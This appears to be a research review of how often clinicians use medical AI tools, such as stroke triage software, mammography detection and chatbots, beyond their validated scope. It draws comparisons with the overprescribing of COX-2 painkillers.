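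A tool meant to help doctors read images can end up replacing them. Blum and colleagues simulated this in the Swiss mammography study by letting a tool intended to assist human readers decide alone which women to recall. With one cut-off for all machines, it missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found through screening. It flagged 18.6% of women, whereas the radiologists had recalled 3.1%, so as the only reader it would have sent six times as many women for further tests. It might still have been valuable as a second opinion, because it flagged 10 of the 15 cancers that came to light within a year of a mammogram.

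Software can do more independent work if its developers build and test it for that. Google's tool was meant to replace one of the two people who read each mammogram in British screening. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this with past records, total reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers found rose by about 18%. A human still read nearly every mammogram, and people settled the disagreements. The number of mammograms needing a further decision rose by 60%.

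## What is known about clinicians using AI tools beyond their scope

There is little direct evidence of how often clinicians use AI tools beyond their scope. In 2022 the FDA expressed concern about how doctors used stroke software but gave no figures. A survey of American hospitals that year found that about a quarter of those with FDA-cleared imaging AI used it on patients both over and under 22, though some of that use may have been within scope. Better figures exist for doctors who ask general-purpose chatbots for help with a diagnosis, but most chatbots have no authorised diagnostic use to exceed.

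### Stroke triage software

On 11 April 2022, the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, about triage software such as ContaCT, which checks brain scans for blocked arteries. The agency wrote that information from real-world use suggested that providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices".

The FDA warned doctors not to rely on the software for a diagnosis, and in particular not to treat an unflagged scan as proof that no artery is blocked. Relying on triage software for a diagnosis is off-label. The agency also warned against using the software to check arteries it wasn't designed or tested for. That is out-of-scope use, but it may still be on-label if the label doesn't specify the arteries. The FDA said either mistake could cause doctors to delay or miss a diagnosis.

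The letter contains no count of doctors, hospitals or patients. The FDA did not describe the information behind its warning, and it mentioned the potential for injury and death without reporting a case of either. It was also concerned with what providers knew, which does not establish how they used the software. A neurologist might wait for the radiologist's report without ever having read the label, or act on the software's result alone in the middle of the night despite knowing the label well.

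Fierce Biotech reported at the time that more than 1,000 hospitals used the platform from Viz.ai, which makes ContaCT. The FDA might have sent the same letter after a few worrying reports or after discovering a widespread habit. The letter is therefore reasonable evidence that regulators had seen signs of misuse, but it doesn't show how common misuse was.

In July 2023 the FDA added a newly published study to the letter, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst et al., 2023). The study compared the software's results with the original radiology reports for scans of consecutive patients with suspected strokes at two hospitals, each of which had a different product.

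| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the manufacturer | 97% | 87.8% |
| Sensitivity in the main front arteries | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity with the next branches added | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity in all the major arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no software result | 79 of 704 (11%) | 20 of 642 (3%) |

Hospital B's product was presumably ContaCT, because the manufacturer's figures for it match those from ContaCT's FDA test. It did as well in the main arteries as its manufacturer had reported. Hospital A's product did worse than its manufacturer had reported even in the main arteries, and no change in doctors' behaviour would have fixed that.

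Both products missed about four in ten blockages when the researchers counted all the major arteries. A doctor who took the absence of an alert to mean that no large artery was blocked would have been wrong far more often than the manufacturers' figures suggest. Doctors could not easily have worked this out from those figures. Hospital B's manufacturer did not specify which arteries its figures covered. Hospital A's manufacturer named the middle cerebral artery, and a doctor could reasonably have assumed that this included the branches where the software did poorly. Some scans also produced no result, and a doctor waiting for an alert might not realise that the software had failed to analyse them.

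Kunst and colleagues measured how risky it would be to rely on an unflagged scan, but not how many doctors did so. The American College of Radiology (2023), some of whose members took part in the study, described how doctors could come to rely on one. The software sends its results to the stroke team's phones with little or no warning that they are for triage only, and the team may see them before a radiologist has checked the scan. The College called this a potential risk. It represents radiologists, who have a professional interest in staying involved, but the concern is plausible and matches the FDA's.

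*CATalyze-AI*, a 2026 study, recorded what doctors did after seeing the software's output. It followed stroke patients in a network where smaller hospitals transfer suitable patients to a larger one for thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot. The software gave each scan a high or low probability of a blockage. Of 69 patients with a low probability on an ordinary CT scan, 20 (29%) still had a thrombectomy, as did 14 of 54 (26%) with a low probability on a scan taken with dye. The 20 patients in the first group were about a third of the 61 who had the procedure after an ordinary scan, and they would have gone without it if their doctors had treated a low probability as ruling out a blockage.

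This is useful evidence against the idea that doctors routinely let such software rule out a stroke. But it comes from one network and can't show how many other patients missed a thrombectomy because a low probability from the software reassured a clinician. *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025), a review for stroke specialists, notes "a surprising lack of information" about who uses these programs and how they perform in practice.

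### Children and people without symptoms

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* comes closest to counting out-of-scope use. Between May and August 2022, Pew and a research firm surveyed hospital leaders, radiologists, IT staff and other health professionals. Of 491 respondents, 44% said their hospital used AI for medical imaging. Among the hospitals with FDA-cleared tools, 62% used them only on patients aged 22 or over, and 24% used them on younger patients as well.

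Based on the published percentages, about 130 hospitals had FDA-cleared tools, so the 24% is roughly 30 hospitals, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The age of 22 comes from the FDA's device rules, which count anyone younger as a paediatric patient, as Nelson and colleagues explain. The 24% would therefore include a hospital that ran its stroke software on a 20-year-old as well as one that ran a chest X-ray tool on babies.

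Some of this use was probably off-label. According to the American College of Radiology's *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients*, none of the triage, detection or diagnosis tools that the FDA had cleared by 2022 was intended for children. Tools of these kinds were common in Pew's survey, where 82% of hospitals used AI to interpret or analyse images and 48% used it to prioritise the reading queue.

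But fewer than a quarter of hospitals may have been breaking their tools' labels. Some may have used other kinds of software on children, such as programs that sharpen an image or measure something in it, and others may have had tools whose labels did not mention age. Pew also counted hospitals rather than patients, so a hospital that used a tool on one teenager a year counted the same as one that used it on children every day.

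Hospitals often lacked details of the data used to train and validate their tools, and without those details they could hardly have known which of their patients fell within the validated scope. Of the hospitals with FDA-cleared tools, 34% said they had received these details for every tool, 20% for some, and 13% for none, while 23% weren't sure.

The figures are now four years old, and Pew notes that AI use in health care has grown greatly since. Tools made for children remain scarce. AuntMinnie's *Physicians prod FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout* reports a count in which 18 of 723 radiology devices (about 2.5%) were labeled specifically for children. The researchers who did the count listed off-label use of adult devices in children among the field's challenges, but the article gives no estimate of how often this happens.

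Research on how adult tools perform in children doesn't show whether hospitals use them on children in ordinary care. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, tested the accuracy of adult chest X-ray software on children's images. Nelson and colleagues' example doesn't show how clinicians ordinarily behave either, because the doctor in it is hypothetical and unusually diligent.

Pew's survey also found that 19% of hospitals with FDA-cleared tools used AI for opportunistic screening and population health management. Opportunistic screening uses a scan taken for one reason to look for something else, such as hardened heart arteries on a lung scan. Disease is usually rarer in people screened without symptoms, so doctors can easily trust a positive result too much.

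Opportunistic screening is not necessarily out of scope, because some developers may have designed and tested their tools for it. Pew did not ask whether the tools in its survey had been used as labelled, so the 19% is only the share of hospitals that could have made this mistake.

### Chatbots used for diagnosis

When a doctor types a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to make a diagnosis, the term "off-label" does not fit, because a general-purpose chatbot has no label, meaning an official statement of which diseases it can detect and in whom. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the European Union, software intended for diagnosis counts as a medical device and must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use. ChatGPT had not passed one, so the paper calls its use in diagnosis unauthorised.

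Between December 2023 and January 2024, 357 Swedish doctors answered open-ended questions. One described giving ChatGPT a patient's history, examination findings and test results, with identifying details removed, and getting back possible diagnoses. Others used it for rare conditions or symptoms they found hard to interpret. Several had programmed their own tools.

These answers show that the practice already existed when chatbots were much weaker than they are now. We can't estimate from them how common it was, because the survey included only doctors who already used AI, and the researchers found the unauthorised use while reading the free-text replies.

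The headline percentages in later surveys need careful reading. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 81% of American doctors reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice, and 72% reported at least one actual use. Much of this use was for reading and paperwork. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. Only 17% used AI for "assistive diagnosis", up from 12% in 2024.

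Two British surveys also report the use of AI for diagnosis separately from its use for paperwork. *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* (Canagarajah, Saha and colleagues, 2026) covers rheumatologists and their colleagues. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence* covers 1,005 GPs, of whom 25% used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in clinical practice. Of those users, 27% asked it to suggest a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

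| Survey | Dates | Used AI for diagnosis | Used AI for paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | January–February 2026 | 17% | 30% (discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes) |
| Canagarajah and colleagues | June 2025–January 2026 | 21% | 28% (improving the wording of clinical documents) |
| *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence* | January 2025 | 7% | 9% (documents after appointments) |

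The percentages in the last row are shares of all the GPs, calculated from the figures for those who used generative AI.

The American figure is the hardest to interpret because "assistive diagnosis" could mean using an authorised program that marks lesions on a scan or asking a chatbot a question, and the survey did not distinguish between them. Some of the 39% who used AI to summarise research may also have had a particular patient's diagnosis in mind. Doctors expected diagnostic use to grow. Among those who considered it relevant to their practice, 45% were already using it or planned to start within the year.

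Of the 173 people who answered the rheumatology survey's question about clinical use, 36 (21%) used AI to generate differential diagnoses in complex cases, while three used AI-based diagnostic tools, such as software that analyses images. In rheumatology, the specialty that appears most in the coxib studies, diagnosis with AI therefore seems to happen mostly through chatbots and hardly at all through devices with a validated scope. The respondents were volunteers and included nurses, pharmacists and researchers, so the 21% may not hold for rheumatologists in general.

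AI scribes, unlike chatbots, have a defined job, which is to listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026) reports that 40% of 598 British GPs surveyed were using a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *AI Scribes Spread Rapidly Across UK Primary Care*, a trade-press account of the same research, reports that use extends beyond documentation into elements of clinical reasoning. A GP who takes a diagnosis from software its maker intended only for note-taking is using it beyond its purpose in the ordinary sense, but the account doesn't give the number of GPs who do this.

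Doctors in training may lean more towards diagnosis. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of German trainees in general practice, participants most often mentioned using AI to generate differential diagnoses or explore possibilities in unclear cases. A few had asked AI to analyse anonymised pictures of skin problems, the same task that authorised skin-lesion tools perform. A small interview study cannot show how common this is, and three participants described their use as infrequent and cautious.

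Doctors' use of chatbots is evidence that many will seek diagnostic help from a product that no regulator has authorised for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that they would ignore a limit printed on a label, because chatbots usually have no such label. Doctors may also rely on chatbots in a different way from dedicated diagnostic software. A rheumatologist who asks a chatbot for ten possible causes of a puzzling fever can investigate each one before acting, whereas a doctor who sends a patient home because stroke software raised no alert is relying on the software to rule out a stroke.

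### Low uptake and professional caution

Much of the evidence suggests that clinicians use diagnostic AI too little or not at all, which limits how often it can mislead them. In the rheumatology survey, 39% of those asked how often they used AI in clinical practice said never. The American survey implies that 83% of doctors had not adopted AI for diagnosis by early 2026, eight years after the FDA authorised ContaCT. In Pew's 2022 survey, 82% of the hospitals with FDA-cleared tools had only one or two of them.

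Coxibs spread far more quickly, accounting for 55% of American visits involving an NSAID prescription in 2000, their first full year on the market. The comparison is skewed a little against AI, since most doctors prescribe painkillers but few read scans for a living. Uptake is higher among radiologists. *Opportunities and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Radiology* cites a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members in which about half had used AI in their practice and another quarter planned to.

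GPs show similar restraint. The Nuffield Trust's *AI* reports that 28% of 2,108 British GPs used AI in their clinical work in 2025. Eastern Eye's *Three in ten GPs use AI* reports that 57% of those users relied on it for notes and documentation, so about one GP in six used it for this purpose.

Low uptake limits the number of out-of-scope uses but not their share of all uses. If one hospital in ten had a tool and used it mostly on patients outside its validated scope, few patients would be at risk today, but the number would grow as other hospitals bought it, much as coxib overuse grew with the drugs' popularity.

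Even doctors who have a tool may not act on it. In the stroke network that *CATalyze-AI* describes, the software did not shorten the time doctors took to decide on a transfer. The researchers had hoped it would spare patients a second scan, but it did not. Of 62 patients with a high probability of a blockage on the ordinary scan, 21 did not have a thrombectomy. Doctors may have wrongly disregarded a correct result in some of these cases. But some of the results were probably false alarms, and a patient with a real blockage can be unsuitable for the procedure, so the 21 cases do not show how often doctors ignored the software's advice.

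False alarms give doctors a good reason to be sceptical. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* reports that stroke software produces false alerts in as many as 20% to 30% of cases, and warns that clinicians may become less responsive to real ones. If the software checked 1,000 scans, found 87 of 100 blockages and raised 200 false alarms, fewer than a third of its alerts would be correct. A doctor who had learned to discount alerts could easily overlook one of the 87 real ones. False alarms were rarer at the hospitals Kunst and colleagues studied, occurring in about 8% and 2% of patients with no blockage in the main arteries.

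The same AI tool could be both overused and underused, as coxibs were. One doctor might assume a patient is fine because the tool raised no alert, while a colleague in the same hospital ignores its alerts altogether. A survey that records only whether a hospital "uses AI" would count both doctors as users.

Professionals' views on the rules also point towards caution. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, 36 of 42 respondents rated it essential or important that health professionals use AI only for its designed purpose, and 28 of those chose "essential". One respondent rated the rule unimportant. The written comments were more divided, but some respondents who defended flexibility still wanted a safeguard, such as ethical approval.

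The researchers recruited a small sample, partly through social media. Patients were the largest group and only 13 respondents were health professionals, so the results are better evidence of what interested members of the public expect than of what clinicians believe.

The American Medical Association's survey is a better guide to doctors' views. In it, 88% of doctors said it was important that a trusted body validate an AI tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. Among British rheumatology staff, 71% said AI that predicts how well a treatment will work should do better than the average clinician.

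Clinicians don't always follow the standards they state, though. A fifth of the respondents in the same rheumatology survey used AI to suggest diagnoses in complex cases. This could be consistent with their stated standards if they believe that chatbots already meet them, or that a suggestion is less dangerous than a prediction that decides treatment. But doctors who overprescribed coxibs would probably also have agreed that a drug should go to the patients who need it.

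Whitney and colleagues, in an ethical analysis of off-label imaging AI, argue against a complete ban because it could deprive patients of benefits. They think developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients should share responsibility for making such use safe. If they are right, a count of out-of-scope uses would overstate the number of bad decisions. For example, an experienced radiologist might run an adult chest X-ray tool on a ten-year-old, knowing that it works nearly as well at that age, and check the result carefully.

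### Comparing specialists with generalists

None of these studies compares how often specialists and generalists use AI beyond its scope. Pew studied hospitals, Kunst and colleagues studied the software, and the surveys of doctors did not ask whether each use fell within a tool's tested limits. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the radiologist Vivek Bansal gives his opinion that any over-reliance on stroke software may come from time pressure. He adds that neurologists and neurosurgeons know the brain's blood vessels well but may not examine the CT images as closely as a radiologist would. All of these doctors are specialists, so the relevant difference may be between specialists in the disease and specialists in reading the scan.

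In the British surveys, 21% of rheumatology staff and 7% of GPs used AI to suggest diagnoses. This difference probably reflects who answered, although it resembles the higher use of coxibs by American specialists. The GPs took part in a routine monthly survey on various subjects, while the rheumatology questionnaire was about AI and may have attracted people who already used it. Among respondents who used AI clinically, the shares using it for differential diagnosis were much closer, at 33% in rheumatology and 27% among GPs. The GP survey was also done at least five months earlier, and AI use was growing at the time.

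Researchers could settle the matter by adapting the design of the coxib studies. Those studies worked because pharmacies and insurers recorded every prescription, and researchers could match each one with the patient's risk factors and the type of doctor who wrote it. For each run of an AI tool, a hospital would log the software version, the scanner, the patient's age, the reason for the scan, and the specialty of the doctor who received the result. Reviewers who did not know the doctor's specialty would then mark the run as inside or outside the validated scope, and separately as on-label or off-label.

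The log would also have to include patients on whom doctors could have run the tool but did not. Without them, researchers could calculate the share of runs that were out of scope, but could not tell whether doctors were selective about which patients they used it on.

| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Adults seen | 900 | 500 |
| Adults on whom they ran the tool | 450 (50%) | 300 (60%) |
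| Children seen | 100 | 500 |
| Children on whom they ran the tool | 40 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Share of runs that were out of scope | 8% | 33% |
| Rate in adults divided by rate in children | 1.25 | 2.0 |

A third of the specialists' runs were out of scope, four times the generalists' share, because the specialists saw more children. They were still the more selective group, since they were half as likely to run the tool on a child as on an adult. Case mix complicates the coxib comparisons in the same way, and the remedy is to compare specialists with generalists within each patient group.

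Triage software needs a different measure because it usually runs on every eligible scan without anyone choosing to use it, and doctors decide only how to act on the result. Researchers would need to record when the result reached the doctor, when the radiologist's report arrived, and whether the doctor discharged, transferred or treated the patient in between. A discharge after an unflagged scan and before the radiologist's report would be the clearest sign that the doctor had used the software to rule out disease, though the doctor might have had other reasons. Interviews with a sample of the doctors could help to establish why they discharged their patients.

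Vague labels would make many runs impossible to classify as in or out of scope. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found few complete statements of intended use and warned that such gaps increase the risk of off-label use. A study should report unclassifiable runs separately. If 100 of 1,000 runs were clearly out of scope and 300 were unclassifiable, the true out-of-scope rate could be from 10% to 40%. A narrower estimate would require test data from the manufacturer.

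The study would need about 680 runs in each group of doctors to detect a difference between out-of-scope rates of 10% and 15%, if every run were independent. But runs by the same doctor would be correlated, because individual doctors have habits, as the Medicare study of coxibs showed. If each doctor contributed 50 runs and that correlation were 0.05, each group would need about 2,350 runs, or 47 doctors. A single large hospital might not have that many doctors of each kind, but several hospitals with the same software could pool their logs.

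## Whether the causes of COX-2 overuse also act on AI tools

No study has compared how often specialists and generalists use AI beyond its scope, so a prediction from the coxib record depends on why doctors overused coxibs. Some of the proposed reasons apply to software almost unchanged. Others depend on a doctor choosing a product for each patient, which is often not how clinicians come to use AI.

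### Specialists as early adopters

According to a common account, specialists try new drugs first and GPs then copy the specialists. *Factors affecting the uptake of new medicines*, a systematic review, found good support for the first step. Specialists adopted new drugs faster than GPs in 10 of the 16 studies that looked at specialty. *Adoption of new drugs by physicians* suggests that specialists may use different sources of information, have a different attitude to evidence or tolerate more uncertainty, but these explanations are not findings.

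Rofecoxib fits the account only partly. In *Is new drug prescribing in primary care specialist induced?*, Florentinus, Heerdink and colleagues (2009) used pharmacy records for the patients of 103 Dutch GPs to see who wrote each patient's first prescription for a new drug in the six months after it reached the market.

| New drug | Main use | First prescriptions written by specialists | Specialists' patients given the new drug | GPs' patients given the new drug |
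|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmeterol/fluticasone | Asthma and chronic lung disease | 60% | 25% | 4% |
| Tiotropium | Chronic lung disease | 53% | 70% | 27% |
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 42% | 20% | 18% |
| Esomeprazole | Acid reflux | 35% | 11% | 5% |
| Rofecoxib | Arthritis | 23% | 9% | 5% |

The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, cover patients starting either the new drug or an older equivalent. Dutch specialists who started someone on an NSAID were about twice as likely as GPs to choose rofecoxib, much as in the American health plans. GPs still wrote 77% of the first rofecoxib prescriptions because they treated far more patients. Similarly, specialists might be more inclined to use an AI tool beyond its validated scope, but most out-of-scope use could still occur in general practice.

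The Dutch evidence on whether GPs copied specialists is less clear. About a third of the GPs (28 of 85) prescribed rofecoxib before any of their patients had received it from a specialist, so those GPs were not following a specialist's prescription. GPs who had seen a specialist's prescription first did not start prescribing sooner than the others (88 days on average, against 72), which Florentinus and colleagues read as evidence against copying. But a GP who starts early has had little time to see a specialist's prescription, so the GPs who might have been copying were bound to look slower.

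GPs probably copy specialists less with AI tools than with COX-2 drugs. A GP who renews a specialist's prescription continues the specialist's choice, but after a hospital's software has read a scan, the GP has nothing to renew. Specialists will be the first to use most authorised tools because those tools read the images specialists work with. A GP can start using a chatbot without any specialist's example.

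### Expertise and trust in AI advice

Specialists may have prescribed coxibs freely because they trusted their own judgement more than guidelines, but this is a guess, since none of the coxib studies measured confidence. In most experiments with AI, expertise reduces people's reliance on the software. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that experts tend to discount even good advice and novices tend to follow even bad advice.

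*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers it fell less, from 82% to 46%. The size of the effect in practice is unknown, because real products are wrong much less often and no patient depended on these readings.

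Other experiments also found that AI errors affected less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

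Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI had agreed with it.

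This doesn't mean specialists can safely use a tool outside its scope. Most of these experiments tested wrong suggestions, but a doctor who relies on the AI can also be misled when it fails to flag a scan. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten professional mammogram readers from the British breast-screening service. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

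Expertise is also narrow. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) when they had AI help, and interprets this as a sign that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard". Specialists who gain that much from correct advice are presumably following it closely, so they might also follow wrong advice.

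Neither warnings nor training fully protected clinicians from incorrect AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the training had helped.

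*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* compares final accuracy across studies. Among clinicians using AI, juniors did worse than seniors only after the analysis adjusted for the type of scan. Seniors may be better at finding fractures, so this difference is weak evidence of who relies on the software more.

All these experiments start after the AI has produced a result, so none measured the earlier decision to use a tool out of scope, such as by running it on a child or connecting an unfamiliar scanner. A confident radiologist might be more willing to try an adult tool on a ten-year-old because she expects to catch its mistakes. If specialists used tools out of scope twice as often as generalists but believed half as many of the wrong results, the two groups would make the same number of errors. Confidence from expertise seems to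 make doctors less likely to accept AI advice, the opposite of its effect on COX-2 overuse, but it could still encourage them to use AI more widely.

### Habit and software that runs by default

In the Medicare study, the doctor a patient saw predicted who got a coxib far better than the patient's stomach risk did. Doctors form such habits by making the same choice many times, whereas with triage software the hospital usually makes the choice once, when it sets the product up.

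Selectivity then depends on how the hospital configures the software. Software that runs on every scan has a selectivity of 1, the same as a doctor who ignores risk, however careful the hospital's staff are. If the hospital restricts the software to adults, no child's scan goes through it, and selectivity is much better than any doctor achieved in the coxib studies. But a configuration mistake affects everyone who has a scan, whereas a careless prescriber affects only their own patients.

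Doctors can still form habits in how they respond to results. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using AI to find growths in the bowel. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, it has no counterpart among the coxibs, because prescribing celecoxib doesn't make a doctor worse at prescribing ibuprofen. It would also weaken the main protection against out-of-scope errors, which is the doctor's ability to spot them.

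Software also differs from a tablet in that its developer can make it reject a scan it was not built for. This only helps if the doctor understands what the missing result means. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians in which the AI withheld its uncertain predictions. Among the 78 who had used decision-support tools before, AI advice had lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points compared with working alone, and withholding the uncertain predictions restored all of the lost accuracy. Among the 181 who had not, accuracy had fallen by 12 points and recovered by only 3. Their rate of missed cases was also 13 points higher than when they worked alone. Some of them may have taken a withheld prediction as reassurance.

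A hospital can also log every use of an AI tool and the reason for the scan, whereas coxib researchers often had to infer doctors' reasons for prescribing from insurance claims.

### Marketing and price

Companies promoted prescription drugs to doctors and, in the United States, directly to patients. American spending on advertising to patients grew from an estimated $55 million in 1991 to $3.27 billion in 2003, according to *Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of COX-2 Inhibitors* (Spence, Teleki and colleagues, 2005). The researchers surveyed 1,382 members of a Californian health plan who had recently started a coxib or an older NSAID. About 20% had seen or heard a coxib advertisement and asked their doctor about the drug.

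The plan's guideline reserved coxibs for patients at the highest risk of stomach bleeding. Of the patients who had asked, 78% received a coxib when the guideline recommended an older NSAID, compared with 43% of the others. After adjustment for patient and doctor characteristics, the odds were four times as high. Under two looser definitions of risk, the odds were three times as high, but patients who had asked were also much less likely to go without a coxib they needed. Asking seems to have increased coxib prescribing to both high-risk and low-risk patients.

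Advertising to patients probably explains only a small part of the overuse. If the patients who asked had received unneeded coxibs at the same rate as everyone else, about 14% fewer patients in the study would have received them. Even 14% may be too high, since people taking a coxib had more reason to remember an advertisement for one.

Spence and colleagues also found that American specialists' patients were about twice as likely as generalists' patients to receive a coxib against the guideline. This is more direct evidence than the compliance rates from the Midwestern plan, because it separates overuse from underuse. The finding doesn't show that specialists were less selective, since a doctor who prescribes more coxibs to everyone will also overuse them more.

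The effect of marketing to doctors is harder to isolate. Florentinus and colleagues suggest that heavy marketing and low perceived risk helped rofecoxib spread among GPs without specialists taking the lead, but they did not measure either factor.

Patients probably put less pressure on doctors to use AI than they did to prescribe COX-2 drugs, because few patients know which software reads their scans. Companies have to persuade hospitals instead, and hospitals can ask for test data, unlike a patient who has seen a magazine advertisement. Chatbots are an exception, because a patient may consult one at home and bring its answer to the appointment, which puts pressure on the doctor much as a request for a named drug did.

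Insurance may have encouraged overuse by hiding the price of coxibs. The Medicaid comparison showed that payment controls could cut use by 40%. Private insurance was not essential, however, because coxibs were also overused in England. Patients there pay a fixed charge or nothing whichever drug they receive, so the price was at least as well hidden as in the United States. In 2001 NICE, which advises the health service in England, recommended coxibs only for arthritis patients at high risk of stomach trouble, and expected this to cost about £25 million a year. *Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure* found that annual spending on two coxibs and three older NSAIDs had risen by more than £100 million by late 2004, and attributed 81% of the increase to extra prescriptions rather than switching from cheaper drugs.

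The hospital sees the price of an AI tool when it buys the software, but the doctor using it usually does not. Under a flat licence, running the tool on one more patient costs almost nothing, so doctors have even less reason to limit its use than they had with a coxib at $98 a prescription. The incentive to use it is stronger still if an insurer pays for each use, because the hospital or radiologist then earns money every time the software runs. Older mammography software, which insurers paid for in this way, is an example.

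### Perceived safety and missing feedback

Coxibs were new and had a reputation for safety, and the reputation seems to have mattered more. In *Off-label use of orphan medicinal products*, Belgian interviewees discussing drugs for rare diseases said that doctors go off-label more readily with a drug they consider safe and well tolerated. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, an American study, found that off-label use was more common for older drugs than for newer ones, which suggests that newness alone does not encourage it. The English increase in prescribing is also easier to explain by coxibs' reputation for safety than by their newness. Some people in pain had probably gone without an NSAID because of the risk to their stomach, and coxibs appeared to remove that risk.

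Diagnostic software can appear safe for a different reason. It doesn't enter the body, and a second look at a scan seems harmless. The FDA encourages this view by reasoning that a patient whose case is missed by triage software is no worse off than before. There is less sign that doctors trust AI because it is new. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled doctors about as much whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. So the belief in safety that encouraged coxib use also exists for AI, at least in a weaker form.

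Poor feedback applies more fully to AI tools. At about three extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients a year, a doctor with 50 patients on rofecoxib would have seen one extra case about every seven years, and could not have told it apart from those that would have happened anyway.

Doctors using AI may be no better informed. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* points out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had been using it routinely without realising how badly it performed. The program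 failed at its intended task, so hospitals could find a failure outside a tool's scope even harder to notice.

Feedback on diagnostic AI is also lopsided. Doctors find out about false alarms much sooner than missed cancers, so they will learn to distrust alerts much faster than they learn to distrust the absence of an alert.

### Mammography software as a closer precedent

Computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms was early software meant to stop radiologists from overlooking subtle cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how it spread. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare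 population.

*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains that the higher payment was meant to ease a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms for low fees. Payment is the most likely cause of the growth, given the timing, but clinics were also replacing film with digital images in those years, which probably made CAD easier to install. Coxibs had spread faster without any such payment incentive.

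Lehman and colleagues then compared 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

CAD brought no overall benefit. Medicare was paying about $7 extra per mammogram for it and many private insurers more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. Radiologists may have used CAD on the more difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse, but the women in the two groups were similar in age, breast density and family history. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about the last row, which comes from a smaller analysis. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes another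 large study, published in 2011, in which CAD led to more recalls without finding a larger share of cancers.

The software had looked better in tests on selected mammograms, many of which showed cancer, but cancer is rare in ordinary screening. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the false ones.

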